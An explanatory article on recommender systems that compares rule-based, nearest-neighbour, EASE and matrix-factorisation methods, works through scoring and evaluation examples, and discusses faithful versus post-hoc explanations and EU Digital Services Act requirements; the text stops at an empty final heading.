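# Logic-based recommender systems as explainable white-box models, compared with statistical and collaborative methods

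## How recommenders choose items and what it means to explain a choice

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person from a collection too large to browse. Shops use recommenders to choose products, streaming services to choose films and songs, and social media companies to order the posts in a feed. The field took shape in the 1990s. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, start with Tapestry, an email filter that researchers at Xerox PARC developed in 1992. It ran on rules and drew on other people's opinions of a message. In 1994 the GroupLens news recommender used an automatic search for readers of similar taste instead of rules, and most research since has followed its approach.

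Let U be the set of users, I the set of items, and f a function that gives each user-item pair a numerical score estimating how useful the item is to the user. A recommender suggests the item with the highest score for a user or, more often, the N highest-scoring items in order. Recommenders differ in what information f uses and how it turns that information into a score. Explaining a recommendation means showing why the item received its score.

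### The user-item table

Most recommenders start from a table with one row per user and one column per item. As Castells and Jannach explain, early researchers treated recommendation as filling in the table's missing ratings. In the small example below, the two question marks in Ben's row are the ratings to predict.

| User | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D | Item E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 4 | ? | ? |
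| Carla | 5 | | 4 | 2 | |
| Dev | | 2 | 4 | | 5 |
| Ella | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Carla gave A and C the same ratings as Ben did, and rated D low. Dev matches Ben on B and C, and gave E a 5. Ella, who disagrees with Ben about both A and B, liked D and disliked E. All four users gave C a 4, so agreement on it doesn't show whose taste is closest to Ben's. Based on the other ratings, E looks like a better recommendation for Ben than D. This reasoning uses only the ratings and requires no information about the items themselves.

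Star ratings are explicit feedback. Recent research works more with implicit feedback, where the table holds a 1 if somebody watched or bought the item and a blank otherwise. Implicit feedback is noisier because a blank may mean that the person disliked the item or never came across it, and a purchase does not prove that the buyer liked it.

### Three families of recommender

Collaborative filtering predicts what a user will like from the recorded behaviour of many users, without using descriptions of the items. Content-based recommendation predicts it from descriptions of the items and of what that user likes. Knowledge-based recommendation matches items to the wishes a user states at the time, usually in a short dialogue, by explicit rules or a similarity measure. The table below follows a comparison in *Knowledge-based recommender systems* by Uta, Felfernig and colleagues (2024).

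| Family | Input about the person | Other input |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | Past behaviour | Past behaviour of similar users |
| Content-based | Past behaviour | Descriptions of the items |
| Knowledge-based | Current wishes | Descriptions of the items, with rules or similarity measures |

Collaborative filtering is easy to set up because nobody has to describe the items, and it can surprise users with items unlike those they already know. It has little data to use when a user or an item is new, which researchers call the cold-start problem. A content-based system can recommend a new item as soon as it has a description, but it still needs some history from the user and tends to recommend items similar to those in that history. Uta and colleagues give the example of a listener who buys *Personal Jesus* by Depeche Mode and then gets a recommendation for the Johnny Cash version.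 Both methods work less well for things people buy rarely, since someone who last bought a car ten years ago may want a quite different one today. A system that asks users what they currently want avoids this problem.

Uta and colleagues illustrate how a knowledge-based system works with a shop that sells survey software in five configurations. One constraint requires the statistics feature in any configuration with A/B testing (comparing two versions of something on different groups of people). Another rules out A/B testing under a free licence. A customer who wants A/B testing gets two candidates, both priced at 100. If the customer also wants it for free, there are no candidates, but the system can still explain why by showing the constraint that prevents a match. The drawback is the labour needed from domain experts and engineers, who have to work out the rules together, and Uta and colleagues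 warn of high setup costs.

A shop can also find rules without experts, by searching its sales records for patterns such as "60% of people who buy bread also buy milk", and then recommend milk to people who buy bread. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI*, class these association rules as collaborative because they come from the purchases of all customers. Using rules rather than numbers therefore doesn't determine where a recommender gets its information, so a logic-based recommender can belong to any of the three families. Many commercial services are hybrids that combine several methods and then adjust the ranking with business rules, for instance to meet marketing goals.

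### A score without a reason

Matrix factorisation was for many years the leading method of collaborative filtering. It gives each user and item a short list of numbers, called a vector, and scores a user and an item by multiplying their vectors position by position and adding up the products. Training starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until the scores come close to the ratings already in the table, typically by reducing the sum of the squared errors. The same vectors are then used to compute scores for the blank cells. Each position in the vectors is a latent factor, and the numbers there describe users and items but are learned in training and have no assigned meaning.

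Suppose there are two factors. A user, Ana, has the vector (1.2, −0.4), and a film has the vector (0.9, 0.5). The score is

1.2 × 0.9 + (−0.4) × 0.5 = 1.08 − 0.20 = 0.88.

The score of 0.88 matters mainly because it is higher than the scores of other films. A film with the vector (0.2, −0.9) would get 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60 and appear further down Ana's list.

The 1.08 does not by itself explain the recommendation, even though the first factor contributed nearly everything, because nobody decided what that factor stands for. An analyst could look up the films with high values on it, notice that many are thrillers, and call it the thriller factor, but nothing in the training guarantees that this guess is right.

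The split into two products also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, so it cannot represent Ana's reasons. If the vectors of all users and films are rotated by 45 degrees, Ana's vector becomes roughly (1.13, 0.57) and the film's becomes (0.28, 0.99). The products are now 0.32 and 0.56, but their sum is still 0.88. Every other score in the table also stays the same, so the rotated model fits the ratings exactly as well and makes identical recommendations. Yet the first factor, which dominated before, now contributes the smaller share, and the second counts in the film's favour instead of against it.

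Zhang and Chen (2020) note in *Explainable Recommendation* that a service can hardly justify a recommendation to users by saying only that the item got a higher predicted score. Other kinds of collaborative filtering allow better explanations, notably item-based filtering, which can refer to things the user already liked.

### A rule and its derivation

A rule can recommend the same film to Ana:

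*If Ana likes thrillers and the film is a thriller, then recommend the film to Ana.*

The part before "then" contains two atoms. An atom is the smallest statement in a rule that can be true or false, here "Ana likes thrillers" and "the film is a thriller". A rule is a statement that if certain atoms hold, a conclusion follows, with certainty or with a weight. When the system applies the rule it produces a derivation, the chain of facts and rules that leads to a conclusion:

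1. Ana likes thrillers (a fact from her profile).
2. The film is a thriller (a fact from the catalogue).
3. If Ana likes thrillers and the film is a thriller, then recommend the film to Ana (the rule).
4. Recommend the film to Ana (from 1, 2 and 3).

Ana or a developer can dispute individual lines of this explanation, but they have no comparable way to dispute the −0.4 in her vector. If Ana no longer likes thrillers, she can correct line 1, and the recommendation disappears unless another rule supports it. If the catalogue has mislabelled a romance, a developer can find the mistake in line 2.

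The rule is also much cruder than the score. It recommends every thriller in the catalogue equally strongly, so the system needs something else, such as further rules with weights, to rank them. Rules don't automatically make good explanations either. Zhang and Chen recall that the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s often gave correct diagnoses but could not explain them, and they cite Clancey's 1982 work showing that explaining a prediction takes far more knowledge than making it. In Ana's case, line 1 is an obvious weak spot, because if an opaque program guessed from her clicks that she likes thrillers, the four lines leave out most of how the system reached its recommendation.

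### What counts as an explanation

A white-box model is one whose whole computation, from input to output, a person can read and follow. The thriller rule qualifies. Matrix factorisation is harder to classify because anyone can check the multiplication, but nobody can interpret it, since the numbers being multiplied don't correspond to anything with a name.

An explanation by construction is the computation that produced the recommendation, or an exact part of it. Ana's derivation is an example. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second procedure, run after an opaque model has made its recommendation. LIME, a widely used procedure of this kind, makes small changes to the input, records how the opaque model's output changes, and fits a surrogate (a simpler model that imitates an opaque one) to the results. LIME's surrogate imitates the opaque model only for inputs close to the one behind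 a single recommendation.

The literature uses several names for this divide. Zhang and Chen write "model-intrinsic" and "model-agnostic", while Li and colleagues write "model-based" and "post-hoc". They also do not always sort methods in the same way. One example is attention weights, numbers that neural networks often use to set how much each part of the input counts at some step. Li and colleagues discuss explanations from attention weights under model-based methods, but Zhang and Chen mention attention together with post-hoc models, as a technique for explaining models that are not interpretable in themselves. A method's label is therefore a poor guide to whether its explanation is the actual computation, and one has to look at the system.

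An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the output. Fidelity, which is easier to measure, is the share of cases in which a simpler surrogate model agrees with the model it explains. People often confuse the two. Suppose an opaque recommender promotes whatever most people watched last week, and its surrogate is the thriller rule. If last week's hits were mostly thrillers, the two might agree on 90 films out of 100, a fidelity of 0.90. "Because it is a thriller" would still be the wrong explanation for all 90 films, but the error would become apparent only when the public's taste changed. Supporters of explanation by construction argue that it avoids this gap between fidelity and faithfulness because it uses no surrogate.

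Faithfulness also differs from persuasiveness. Zhang and Chen list both transparency and persuasiveness among the benefits of explainable recommendation, and they compare post-hoc explanation to a person who decides first and finds the justification later. For example, a shop might move a film up Ana's list because it earns more on that film, but print "because you like thrillers" underneath. This may well persuade her to watch, since she does like thrillers and the film is one, but it omits the reason the film moved up. An explanation can also be faithful but useless to her, such as "because the dot product of your vector and the film's is 0.88". Studies that find that users trust a system more, or click more, once it shows explanations measure persuasion or satisfaction and don't test whether the explanations were true.

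### Measuring accuracy

Researchers mostly compare recommenders by accuracy, which is a separate question. They usually hide some of each user's ratings or purchases, train the model on the rest, and check its output against the hidden part.

When a recommender predicts ratings, the natural measure is the size of its errors. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between predicted and true ratings. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared distance, so one large error raises the RMSE more than several small errors with the same total. Suppose the true ratings of three films are 4, 2 and 5 and the model predicts 3.5, 2.5 and 3. The errors are 0.5, 0.5 and 2, so the MAE is 1.0 and the RMSE is about 1.22.

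People usually see a short list of items rather than predicted ratings. Castells and Jannach report that attention has moved from rating prediction, the task of the Netflix Prize competition, to the quality of the top N items. For a list of k recommendations, Recall@k is the share of all wanted items that appear in the list. NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also counts wanted items in the list, but weights those in higher positions more heavily. In its common form, a wanted item in position p counts as 1/log₂(p + 1) before normalisation.

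Suppose the test data contain three films that Ana later watched. The system shows her five films, and the first and third on its list are among those three.

| Position | Wanted by Ana | Credit available | Credit earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | no | 0.63 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | no | 0.43 | 0 |
| 5 | no | 0.39 | 0 |

The list contains two of the three wanted films, so Recall@5 is 2/3, or 0.67. Its total credit is 1.50. The best possible list would have all three wanted films at the top, for a total of 1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13. NDCG@5 is therefore 1.50/2.13, or 0.70. If the two wanted films were in positions 4 and 5 instead, Recall@5 would still be 0.67, but NDCG@5 would fall to 0.38.

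Lower values are better for MAE and RMSE, and higher values are better for recall and NDCG. According to the review *Recommender Systems* (2012), recall depends on the length of the list, unlike the rating errors. Lengthening a list can add wanted items but never remove them, so a Recall@20 from one paper and a Recall@5 from another are not comparable. The hidden data are also incomplete, because if Ana never came across a film she would have loved, the test counts recommending it as a miss.

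### Who asks for explanations

Users want to know whether a suggestion is worth their time or money, and developers want to know why a system goes wrong. Li and colleagues mention trust and better decisions as benefits of explanation for users, and debugging and control as benefits for developers. A developer tracking down a fault needs a faithful explanation, even if it is long and ugly, while a shopper will seldom read past the first line.

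The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, in October 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024. Article 27, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires platforms to set out in their terms and conditions, in plain language, "the main parameters used in their recommender systems" and any options users have for changing them. Platforms must explain why they suggest certain information, including at least the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Where a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, from the place where the content appears. Article 38 also requires very large platforms, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as such, to offer for each recommender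 at least one option that does not rely on profiling.

These two articles remain the act's main provisions on recommenders. In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The guidelines state that platforms should not nudge people towards the profiling option, and should stop collecting data to profile them while the non-profiling option is active. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission enforces the rules for the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, while national authorities deal with the rest.

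AliExpress is an example of how a marketplace can comply with the EU's Digital Services Act. Chapman (2025), in *Lessons From AliExpress’ Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that the company's commitments to the Commission, announced on 18 June 2025, cover the transparency of its recommenders. According to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding*, AliExpress must explain in plain language how it recommends products, and keep this information in its terms and conditions, in its transparency centre and on the search results page.

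As worded, Article 27 concerns the system in general and does not entitle Ana to know why the platform recommended a particular film to her. A platform that uses matrix factorisation could probably comply by describing the inputs and their importance, such as viewing history and the ratings of similar users. The act goes further for advertisements, since Article 26 requires a platform to give people information about the main parameters behind each advertisement they see, directly accessible from the advertisement.

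## Collaborative filtering that shows its working: neighbours and linear item weights

Nearest-neighbour filtering and a linear model called EASE are statistical recommenders that use one number for each pair of items instead of the unnamed latent factors of matrix factorisation. The score of a new film therefore breaks down into contributions from films the user has already watched, and anyone can see which of those films raised the score and by how much.

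### Item-based nearest neighbours

Amazon developed item-based nearest-neighbour filtering in 1998. The method recommends items whose audiences overlap with those of items the user already likes. In a large shop, an item usually has many more ratings than a single customer has given, so similarities between items change slowly. The shop can calculate them in advance and look them up when a customer arrives.

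Suppose 14 people have watched one or more of three films, A, B and C.

| Films watched | People |
|---|---|
| A only | 2 |
| C only | 2 |
| A and B | 4 |
| B and C | 4 |
| A, B and C | 2 |

Film A has 8 viewers, B has 10 and C has 8. Six people watched both A and B, six watched both B and C, and two watched both A and C.

Ana is not one of the 14. She has seen A and B, and the system has to predict how she will like C. It first calculates how similar C is to each film she knows. A common measure is the cosine, which for data like these is the number of shared viewers divided by the square root of the product of the two audiences:

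- similarity of A and C = 2 / √(8 × 8) = 0.25
- similarity of B and C = 6 / √(10 × 8) = 0.67

Next, the system picks the films in Ana's history that are most similar to C, usually up to some fixed number. These are C's neighbours, and here both films qualify. Finally, it averages Ana's own ratings of the neighbours, weighted by similarity. If she gave A two stars and B five, the prediction for C is

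(0.25 × 2 + 0.67 × 5) / (0.25 + 0.67) = 3.85 / 0.92 = 4.2 stars.

With implicit feedback there are no star ratings to average, so the system can add up the similarities, which gives C a score of 0.92. B contributes most in both versions, so the service can show "because you watched B".

This sentence is an explanation by construction, since B's term is an exact part of the calculation. It is also easy to act on: if a flatmate watched and rated B on Ana's account, she can delete the rating, and the prediction drops to two stars. A developer who doubts the 0.67 can trace it back to three counts. But the sentence leaves out A, which lowered the prediction from 5 stars to 4.2.

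With this kind of data, the cosine can never fall below zero, so it cannot show that people who watched one film were less likely to watch another. Every shared viewer counts as evidence that two films belong together, so A and C get a similarity of 0.25, even though only 2 of A's 8 viewers watched C, compared with all 6 of the people who had not watched A.

### EASE: learning all the weights together

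Steck (2019) introduced EASE, a model that can learn such negative relationships, in *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data*. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its own input. Most have hidden layers between input and output, but EASE has none, which is why it is called shallow. Steck found it at least as accurate as much more complicated models on most of the datasets tested.

Let X be the user-item table, with a 1 where a user watched a film and a 0 elsewhere, and let W hold a weight from every film i to every film j. The score of film j for user u is

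S(u, j) = Σᵢ X(u, i) · W(i, j).

Since X(u, i) is 0 for every film the user has not watched, the score is the sum of the weights from the watched films to film j.

Training looks for the W that minimises

‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖², with W(i, i) = 0 for every film.

The first part is the total squared difference between the table and the scores. The second part penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without the condition on W(i, i), the model could reproduce the table by letting each film predict itself, without learning anything about other films. Srisoparp and Ponnoprat (2026), in *Discovering Topics from Linear Autoencoders*, describe each column of such a matrix as a linear regression that predicts who watched one film from the other films they watched.

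Most recommenders need many rounds of gradual adjustment, but a formula gives the solution for EASE directly:

P = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ and W(i, j) = −P(i, j) / P(j, j) for i ≠ j.

XᵀX is a table of co-occurrences. Its entry for films i and j is the number of people who watched both, and its diagonal holds the size of each film's audience. Adding λI increases each diagonal entry by λ. For the 14 viewers above and λ = 2, the matrix to invert is

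| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| **B** | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| **C** | 2 | 6 | 10 |

and its inverse, P, is the following table with every entry divided by 576:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 84 | −48 | 12 |
| **B** | −48 | 96 | −48 |
| **C** | 12 | −48 | 84 |

The weight from B to C is 48/84 = 0.57, and the weight from A to C is −12/84 = −0.14. The full set of weights is

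| From \ to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.50 | −0.14 |
| **B** | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |
| **C** | −0.14 | 0.50 | 0 |

Ana has watched A and B, so her score for C is −0.14 + 0.57 = 0.43. Somebody who had watched only B would get 0.57. This difference matches the original data, in which all four people who watched B without A went on to watch C, but only two of the six who watched both did. The complete explanation of Ana's score is that watching B raises it by 0.57 and watching A lowers it by 0.14.

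Steck argues that nearest-neighbour methods are wrong to take similarities directly from the co-occurrence matrix instead of its inverse, P. Inverting the matrix takes all the other films into account at once. If the data follow a normal distribution, a zero in P means that two films are unrelated once we know every other film the person has watched. About 60% of the weights were negative on all the datasets in Steck's experiments, and setting them to zero lowered NDCG@100 on the Netflix data from 0.393 to 0.373.

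For a given λ, the training problem of EASE has exactly one solution, so its weights are not arbitrary in the way latent factors are. But they do depend on λ. With λ = 10 instead of 2, the weight from A to C becomes +0.01, and A changes from a reason against recommending C to a very slight reason for it. Developers pick the λ that gives the best recommendations on held-out data, and the best values in Steck's three largest datasets ranged from about 200 to 1,000. The two-line explanation therefore describes one trained model exactly, but it is weaker evidence about how the films relate to each other.

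EASE's weights are also harder to explain than its scores. Ana can follow 0.57 − 0.14 = 0.43 without any training, but explaining why the second number is −0.14 involves every entry of the matrix, and Steck's Netflix data contained 17,769 films. A neighbour similarity is cruder, but three counts are enough to explain it.

Later linear autoencoders mostly keep the readable score. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Linear Autoencoder Recommenders with Decoupled Expected Quadratic Loss*, change the training objective by hiding some interactions at random, but their scores are still sums of item weights over a user's history. Mallea, Nebot and Mugica (2026), in *Alternatives to Shallow Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering*, learn weights between users instead. Their version improved on EASE on two of three datasets, but its score for a film is a sum over the other people who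 watched it, so an exact explanation would have to name strangers. They also built a combined model that multiplies user weights, the user-item table and item weights together. It beat EASE by 3.7% and 6.3% in nDCG@100 on the same two datasets. Its scores are still exact sums, but every interaction in the table can contribute a term to each one, and with more than a million interactions in each dataset, the sums are too long for anyone to read.

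### From a hundred terms to one sentence

Even plain EASE produces long sums. The learned weight matrix is dense, with hardly any zero entries, so nearly every film in a user's history affects every score. Steck's Netflix data held about 57 million interactions by 463,435 users, or roughly 123 films per user. Scores for heavy viewers will have several hundred terms, but a screen has room for perhaps three titles.

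How much of the score do three titles cover? Suppose Ana has now watched 120 films and the service recommends a new one with a score of 0.38, made up as follows:

| Terms | Sum |
|---|---|
| Three largest positive terms (printed) | 0.22 |
| All other positive terms | 0.61 |
| All negative terms | −0.45 |
| Score | 0.38 |

The three printed titles contribute 0.22 of the 0.38 total, or 58%, but this overstates their influence because the other positive and negative terms largely cancel out. The absolute values of all the terms add up to 1.28, and the three titles make up only 17% of that. A service could disclose this by adding "and 117 other films, some of which counted against it", though readers may not welcome the addition.

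A film gets onto Ana's list because it scores higher than other films, and the largest terms in its score don't necessarily account for the difference. If one of the printed films adds 0.09 to the scores of both the recommended film and the runner-up, it played no part in putting one above the other. A developer can find the films that did by subtracting one sum from the other term by term. This result is also exact, but it explains only why Ana got this film rather than the runner-up.

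Another approach is to train a model whose sums have few terms. SLIM, a forerunner of EASE, uses a penalty that turns many weights into exact zeros, and it does not allow negative weights. In Steck's results on the MovieLens 20M film ratings, EASE reached an NDCG@100 of 0.420, and 0.402 with its negative weights set to zero. SLIM, which has far fewer non-zero weights than either, reached 0.401. In this comparison, the loss seems to come from giving up negative weights, with little further effect from having fewer terms. According to *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), two variants of EASE called MRF and SANSA also produce a sparse matrix, to improve scalability. This would also make explanations shorter.

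Services also have a reason to leave the negative terms out of the explanations they display. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025), an online study with 129 participants, people rated purely positive explanations of film recommendations higher for transparency, trust and satisfaction than explanations that also mentioned drawbacks. The explanations described features of the films rather than users' viewing history, and according to the paper, familiar films and the placement of the negative remarks may have affected the ratings. If the result carries over to item weights, users would find Ana's explanation more transparent without the line about A.

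### Co-occurrence as a reason

The weight behind "Because you watched B" measures only how much people who watched B tended to watch the new film as well, after allowing for the rest of their viewing. The explanation suggests that the two films are similar, and they may share a director, but they may also have appeared side by side on the service's front page in the same week. Neither method uses an atom such as "the film is a thriller", so Ana can't reply that she liked B for its lead actor and can't stand thrillers, and can only remove B from her history.

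Srisoparp and Ponnoprat try to recover something closer to a property from the weights. They adjust the co-occurrence counts so that popular items and very active users don't dominate, then extract topics from the inverted matrix. Each topic is a probability distribution over the items, in effect a list of films that belong together to different degrees. Their proof that the true topics can be recovered assumes, among other things, that every topic has at least one anchor, an item that belongs to no other topic.

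The topics may well help an analyst who wants an overview of the catalogue, but like latent factors, they have no names. They are also estimated from the weights and are not terms in the score, so a service that told Ana "because you like this group of films" would give up the exactness that makes EASE attractive.

### How people respond to these explanations

An exact explanation is of limited use if people misunderstand or ignore it. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl ran one of the first experiments on how people respond to explanations in 2000. According to *Do Social Explanations Work?* (Sharma and Cosley, 2013), the experiment compared 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation and asked people how likely they would be to see the film. The most persuasive was a histogram of similar users' ratings of the film, which directly shows the data used in user-based nearest-neighbour filtering.

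Bilgic and Mooney objected in 2005 that persuading people is the wrong goal. They distinguished promotion (getting someone to try an item) from satisfaction (helping them judge accurately how much they will like it). Their participants rated items based on an explanation, then rated the same items again after a closer look. The neighbour histogram led participants to overestimate how much they would like the items. Their first ratings were more accurate when the explanation listed which of their own earlier ratings had most influenced the recommendation, essentially "because you watched B" with numbers attached.

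Sharma and Cosley tested explanations that name friends in place of anonymous neighbours. They recruited 237 people from a university's student and staff pools, and each participant picked at least 30 unfamiliar musical artists that their Facebook friends liked. The experimenters randomly assigned one of five explanations to each artist and asked how likely the participant was to check the artist out, on a scale from 0 to 10. At least three days later, 175 participants listened to songs by some of the same artists, without explanations, and rated them on the same scale.

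| Explanation | Mean likelihood | Mean rating after listening |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a random friend who likes the artist | 2.08 | 4.57 |
| Number of friends who like the artist | 2.12 | 4.14 |
| Number of Facebook users who like the artist | 2.36 | 4.86 |
| Name of a close friend who likes the artist | 2.52 | 4.57 |
| Name of a close friend and number of friends | 2.71 | 4.63 |

Close friends were more persuasive than random ones, but only by about 0.2 standard deviations. This difference may partly reflect which artists were shown, because the experimenters had to skip any artist that no close friend liked in the close-friend conditions. After people listened to the artists, the differences between the explanations were no longer statistically significant. A person's ratings of the same artist before and after listening had a correlation of only 0.17, so the explanations, along with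 the artist's name and picture, did little to help people predict what they would enjoy.

Naming friends in an explanation can also reduce users' trust. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Sun and colleagues with 341 users of a fitness-plan recommender. Participants trusted recommendations less when the explanation showed that the recommendations relied on friends' social media activity, and preferred those based on their own behaviour. This favours item-based explanations, which mention only the user's own history.

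None of these experiments tested whether people can tell a true explanation from a false one. Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) came closer in *From latent factors to language*. They used a form of matrix factorisation that describes each user as a mixture of five user types, and had a large language model write the explanations. The participants, 326 students and staff of a Belgian university, judged three recommendations each. One group read explanations based on the user types, which the recommender used. Another read explanations that referred to films they had liked, which the recommender did not directly use. A third group read a combination of the two, and a fourth got no explanation.

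Participants rated the explanations based on liked films as slightly more transparent than those based on user types, even though the liked-film explanations were less faithful. The comparison was not entirely fair to the user-type explanations, because the language model had instructions not to mention the factorisation or the weights of the user types. Participants therefore read that *Forrest Gump* "blends an epic and emotional story" and saw nothing of how the system worked. With EASE or a nearest-neighbour recommender, an explanation based on the films a user has watched would also be faithful, since those films are the terms of the sum that produces the score.

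Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, found a larger gap. Their recommender follows paths through a network of facts about films, for example from a film somebody watched to its genre and on to another film of that genre. A language model again wrote the explanations, and 216 participants rated five versions on a scale from 1 to 5. The version based only on the actual path scored lowest, with a mean of 3.12. The highest-scoring version had a mean of 3.63, although the language model had no information about the user's history or the path and had to invent the user's preferences. Length may account for part of this difference, because the path explanations averaged only about 28 words and participants tended to rate longer texts higher. The recommendations were also for users in an existing dataset, so participants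 had less chance of noticing an invented preference than if they had been shown recommendations based on their own viewing history.

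## Explaining an opaque recommender after the fact

Matrix factorisation and neural networks, unlike EASE and nearest-neighbour filtering, do not break a score down into films the user has watched, so a service that uses them needs a second procedure to explain its recommendations. It can fit a readable surrogate model to the recommender's output, delete items from the user's history to see when the recommendation changes, or have a language model write a reason. These methods leave the recommender and its accuracy unchanged, but the reason shown to the user may not reflect how the recommender computed the score.

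### Rules mined from a recommender's output

In 2018, Peake and Wang proposed mining association rules from the output of a matrix factorisation model. Zhang and Chen cite this as an example of post-hoc explanation, although they classify it under rule mining. The rules have the same form as "60% of people who buy bread also buy milk", but they describe what the model recommends instead of what customers buy.

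Suppose 200 users have watched film B, and the model recommends film C to 150 of them. The rule "if a user has watched B, recommend C" agrees with the model for 75% of these users. If Ana has watched B and C appears on her list, the service can tell her that C is there "because you watched B".

An item-based recommender can show the same sentence, but B is a term in its score for C. When the explanation is added to an opaque recommender after the fact, it shows only that B and C go together in the output. Perhaps most people who watched B also watched D, and D raises the score of C. In that case, Ana would still get C if she deleted B from her history.

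### A linear stand-in for one recommendation

LIME-RS adapts LIME to recommenders. It leaves different films out of a viewing history and fits a linear surrogate model that predicts the recommended film's score from the films that remain. It then treats each film's weight in the surrogate as that film's contribution to the score.

Suppose the opaque recommender gives the new film a high score only if Ana has watched both A and B. If all four possible histories are weighted equally, the best-fitting linear surrogate starts at 0.15 and adds 0.30 for each of the two films she has watched.

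| Films in the history | Recommender's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.75 |

According to the surrogate, A and B contribute 0.30 each. If the runner-up scores 0.40, Ana would conclude that she could delete A and the film would still rank first with 0.45. Its score would actually drop to 0.30, because A and B matter only in combination, which a sum of separate weights cannot express.

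### Logic programs fitted to a neural network

A rule can express such a combination easily, so a logic program might make a better surrogate. *Using Inductive Logic Programming to globally approximate Neural Networks for preference learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2022) tried this with ILASP, a system that searches for a logic program to fit a set of examples.

The researchers took 100 popular savoury recipes from an Italian cooking website and asked each participant to rank 21 of them. The rankings gave 210 pairs of recipes per person, each labelled with a preference for the first recipe, a preference for the second, or no clear preference. The researchers trained a separate neural network for each person, and the networks predicted 82.7% of these labels correctly on average. ILASP then received pairs labelled with the network's answers and had to find a program that gave the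 same answers.

The resulting programs consist of penalties and bonuses in order of priority. Fossemò and colleagues give an example that amounts to this:

1. Prefer boiled first courses.
2. Prefer dishes from the oven.
3. Prefer steamed dishes.
4. Avoid meat.
5. Prefer long preparation times.

The program compares two recipes line by line and stops at the first line that separates them. Between roast chicken and steamed fish, it picks the chicken at line 2, without reaching the line about meat. This is easy to follow, but the programs' choices often differed from those of the networks they were supposed to explain.

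| Features available to ILASP | Agreement with the network | Precision | Recall | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 readable features | 62.7% | 39.5% | 39.5% | about 2 hours |
| 10 principal components | 72.1% | 44.8% | 49.0% | 8 seconds |

ILASP's running time grew exponentially with the length and number of the rules, so Fossemò and colleagues had to cut down the 48 features that described a recipe. They tried keeping only the 15 most informative features, and they tried replacing the features with principal components, which are weighted mixtures of all 48. The components gave better agreement in far less time, but a rule about "component 0" is no easier to understand than a latent factor. They left translating such rules for later work.

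These results are averages for ten people, picked partly because their networks performed best. Precision and recall are low mainly because ILASP is bad at reproducing "no clear preference", which requires two recipes to tie on every line of the program.

The researchers also trained ILASP directly on people's own answers. With readable features, it matched 73.5% of those answers, compared with 62.7% of the network's answers when it learned from the network. The two figures are based on different labels, so the comparison is rough. Still, it gives little reason to learn from a neural network if the goal is readable rules about one person's taste.

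### What 80% fidelity leaves open

*Symbolic knowledge extraction for explainable nutritional recommenders* (Magnini, Ciatto and colleagues, 2023) reached a higher fidelity with a decision tree, which sorts recipes by a series of yes-or-no questions about their ingredients. The researchers used 45,723 recipes and 12 synthetic users. Each user had random scores for various ingredients, within ranges the researchers chose, and a recipe's total score determined how likely the user was to like it. The researchers then trained a neural network for each user on half the recipes. The networks were right about 86% of the time on the other half.

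The tree learned from the networks' predictions, and each path through it became a rule. One of them reads:

*If the recipe contains almond and does not contain egg, pepper, lime or milk, then the user likes it.*

Magnini and colleagues allowed at most 50 rules per user and 10 ingredients per rule, because nobody would read hundreds of long rules. The rules agreed with the networks on about 80% of the test recipes.

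Suppose a service uses the network to recommend recipes and the rules only to explain the recommendations. Fidelity covers all recipes, including the many that the service would never recommend, so 80% fidelity does not mean that a given explanation has an 80% chance of being right. The table below shows two imaginary sets of rules for 1,000 recipes, 300 of which the network predicts the user will like.

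| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes that both the network and the rules classify as liked | 100 | 300 |
| Recipes that only the network classifies as liked | 200 | 0 |
| Recipes that only the rules classify as liked | 0 | 200 |
| Fidelity | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the network's 300 choices that a rule supports | 33% | 100% |

Both rule sets disagree with the network on 200 recipes. The first has no rule for two thirds of the recommendations, while the second has a rule for all of them.

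Fidelity can also look high when a user dislikes most things. User 2 in the nutrition data likes only 28% of the recipes, and the network for this user is right 97% of the time. A rule that user 2 dislikes everything would therefore agree with the network on at least 69% of the recipes. The extracted rules agree on 80%, so they improve on this useless rule by at most 11 percentage points.

The service could run both the network and the rules on the recipe and show no explanation if they disagree. The user sees only the explanation and can't make this check. Even if the two agree, the explanation may not be faithful, because the rule might mention almond while the network responded to sugar, which many almond recipes also contain.

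The fidelity of the particular rule behind an explanation would be a somewhat more useful figure. If the almond rule covers 400 recipes and matches the network's output on 390 of them, the user knows that the rule is a good guide to that output, but not whether the network responded to almond.

### Replacing the network with its rules

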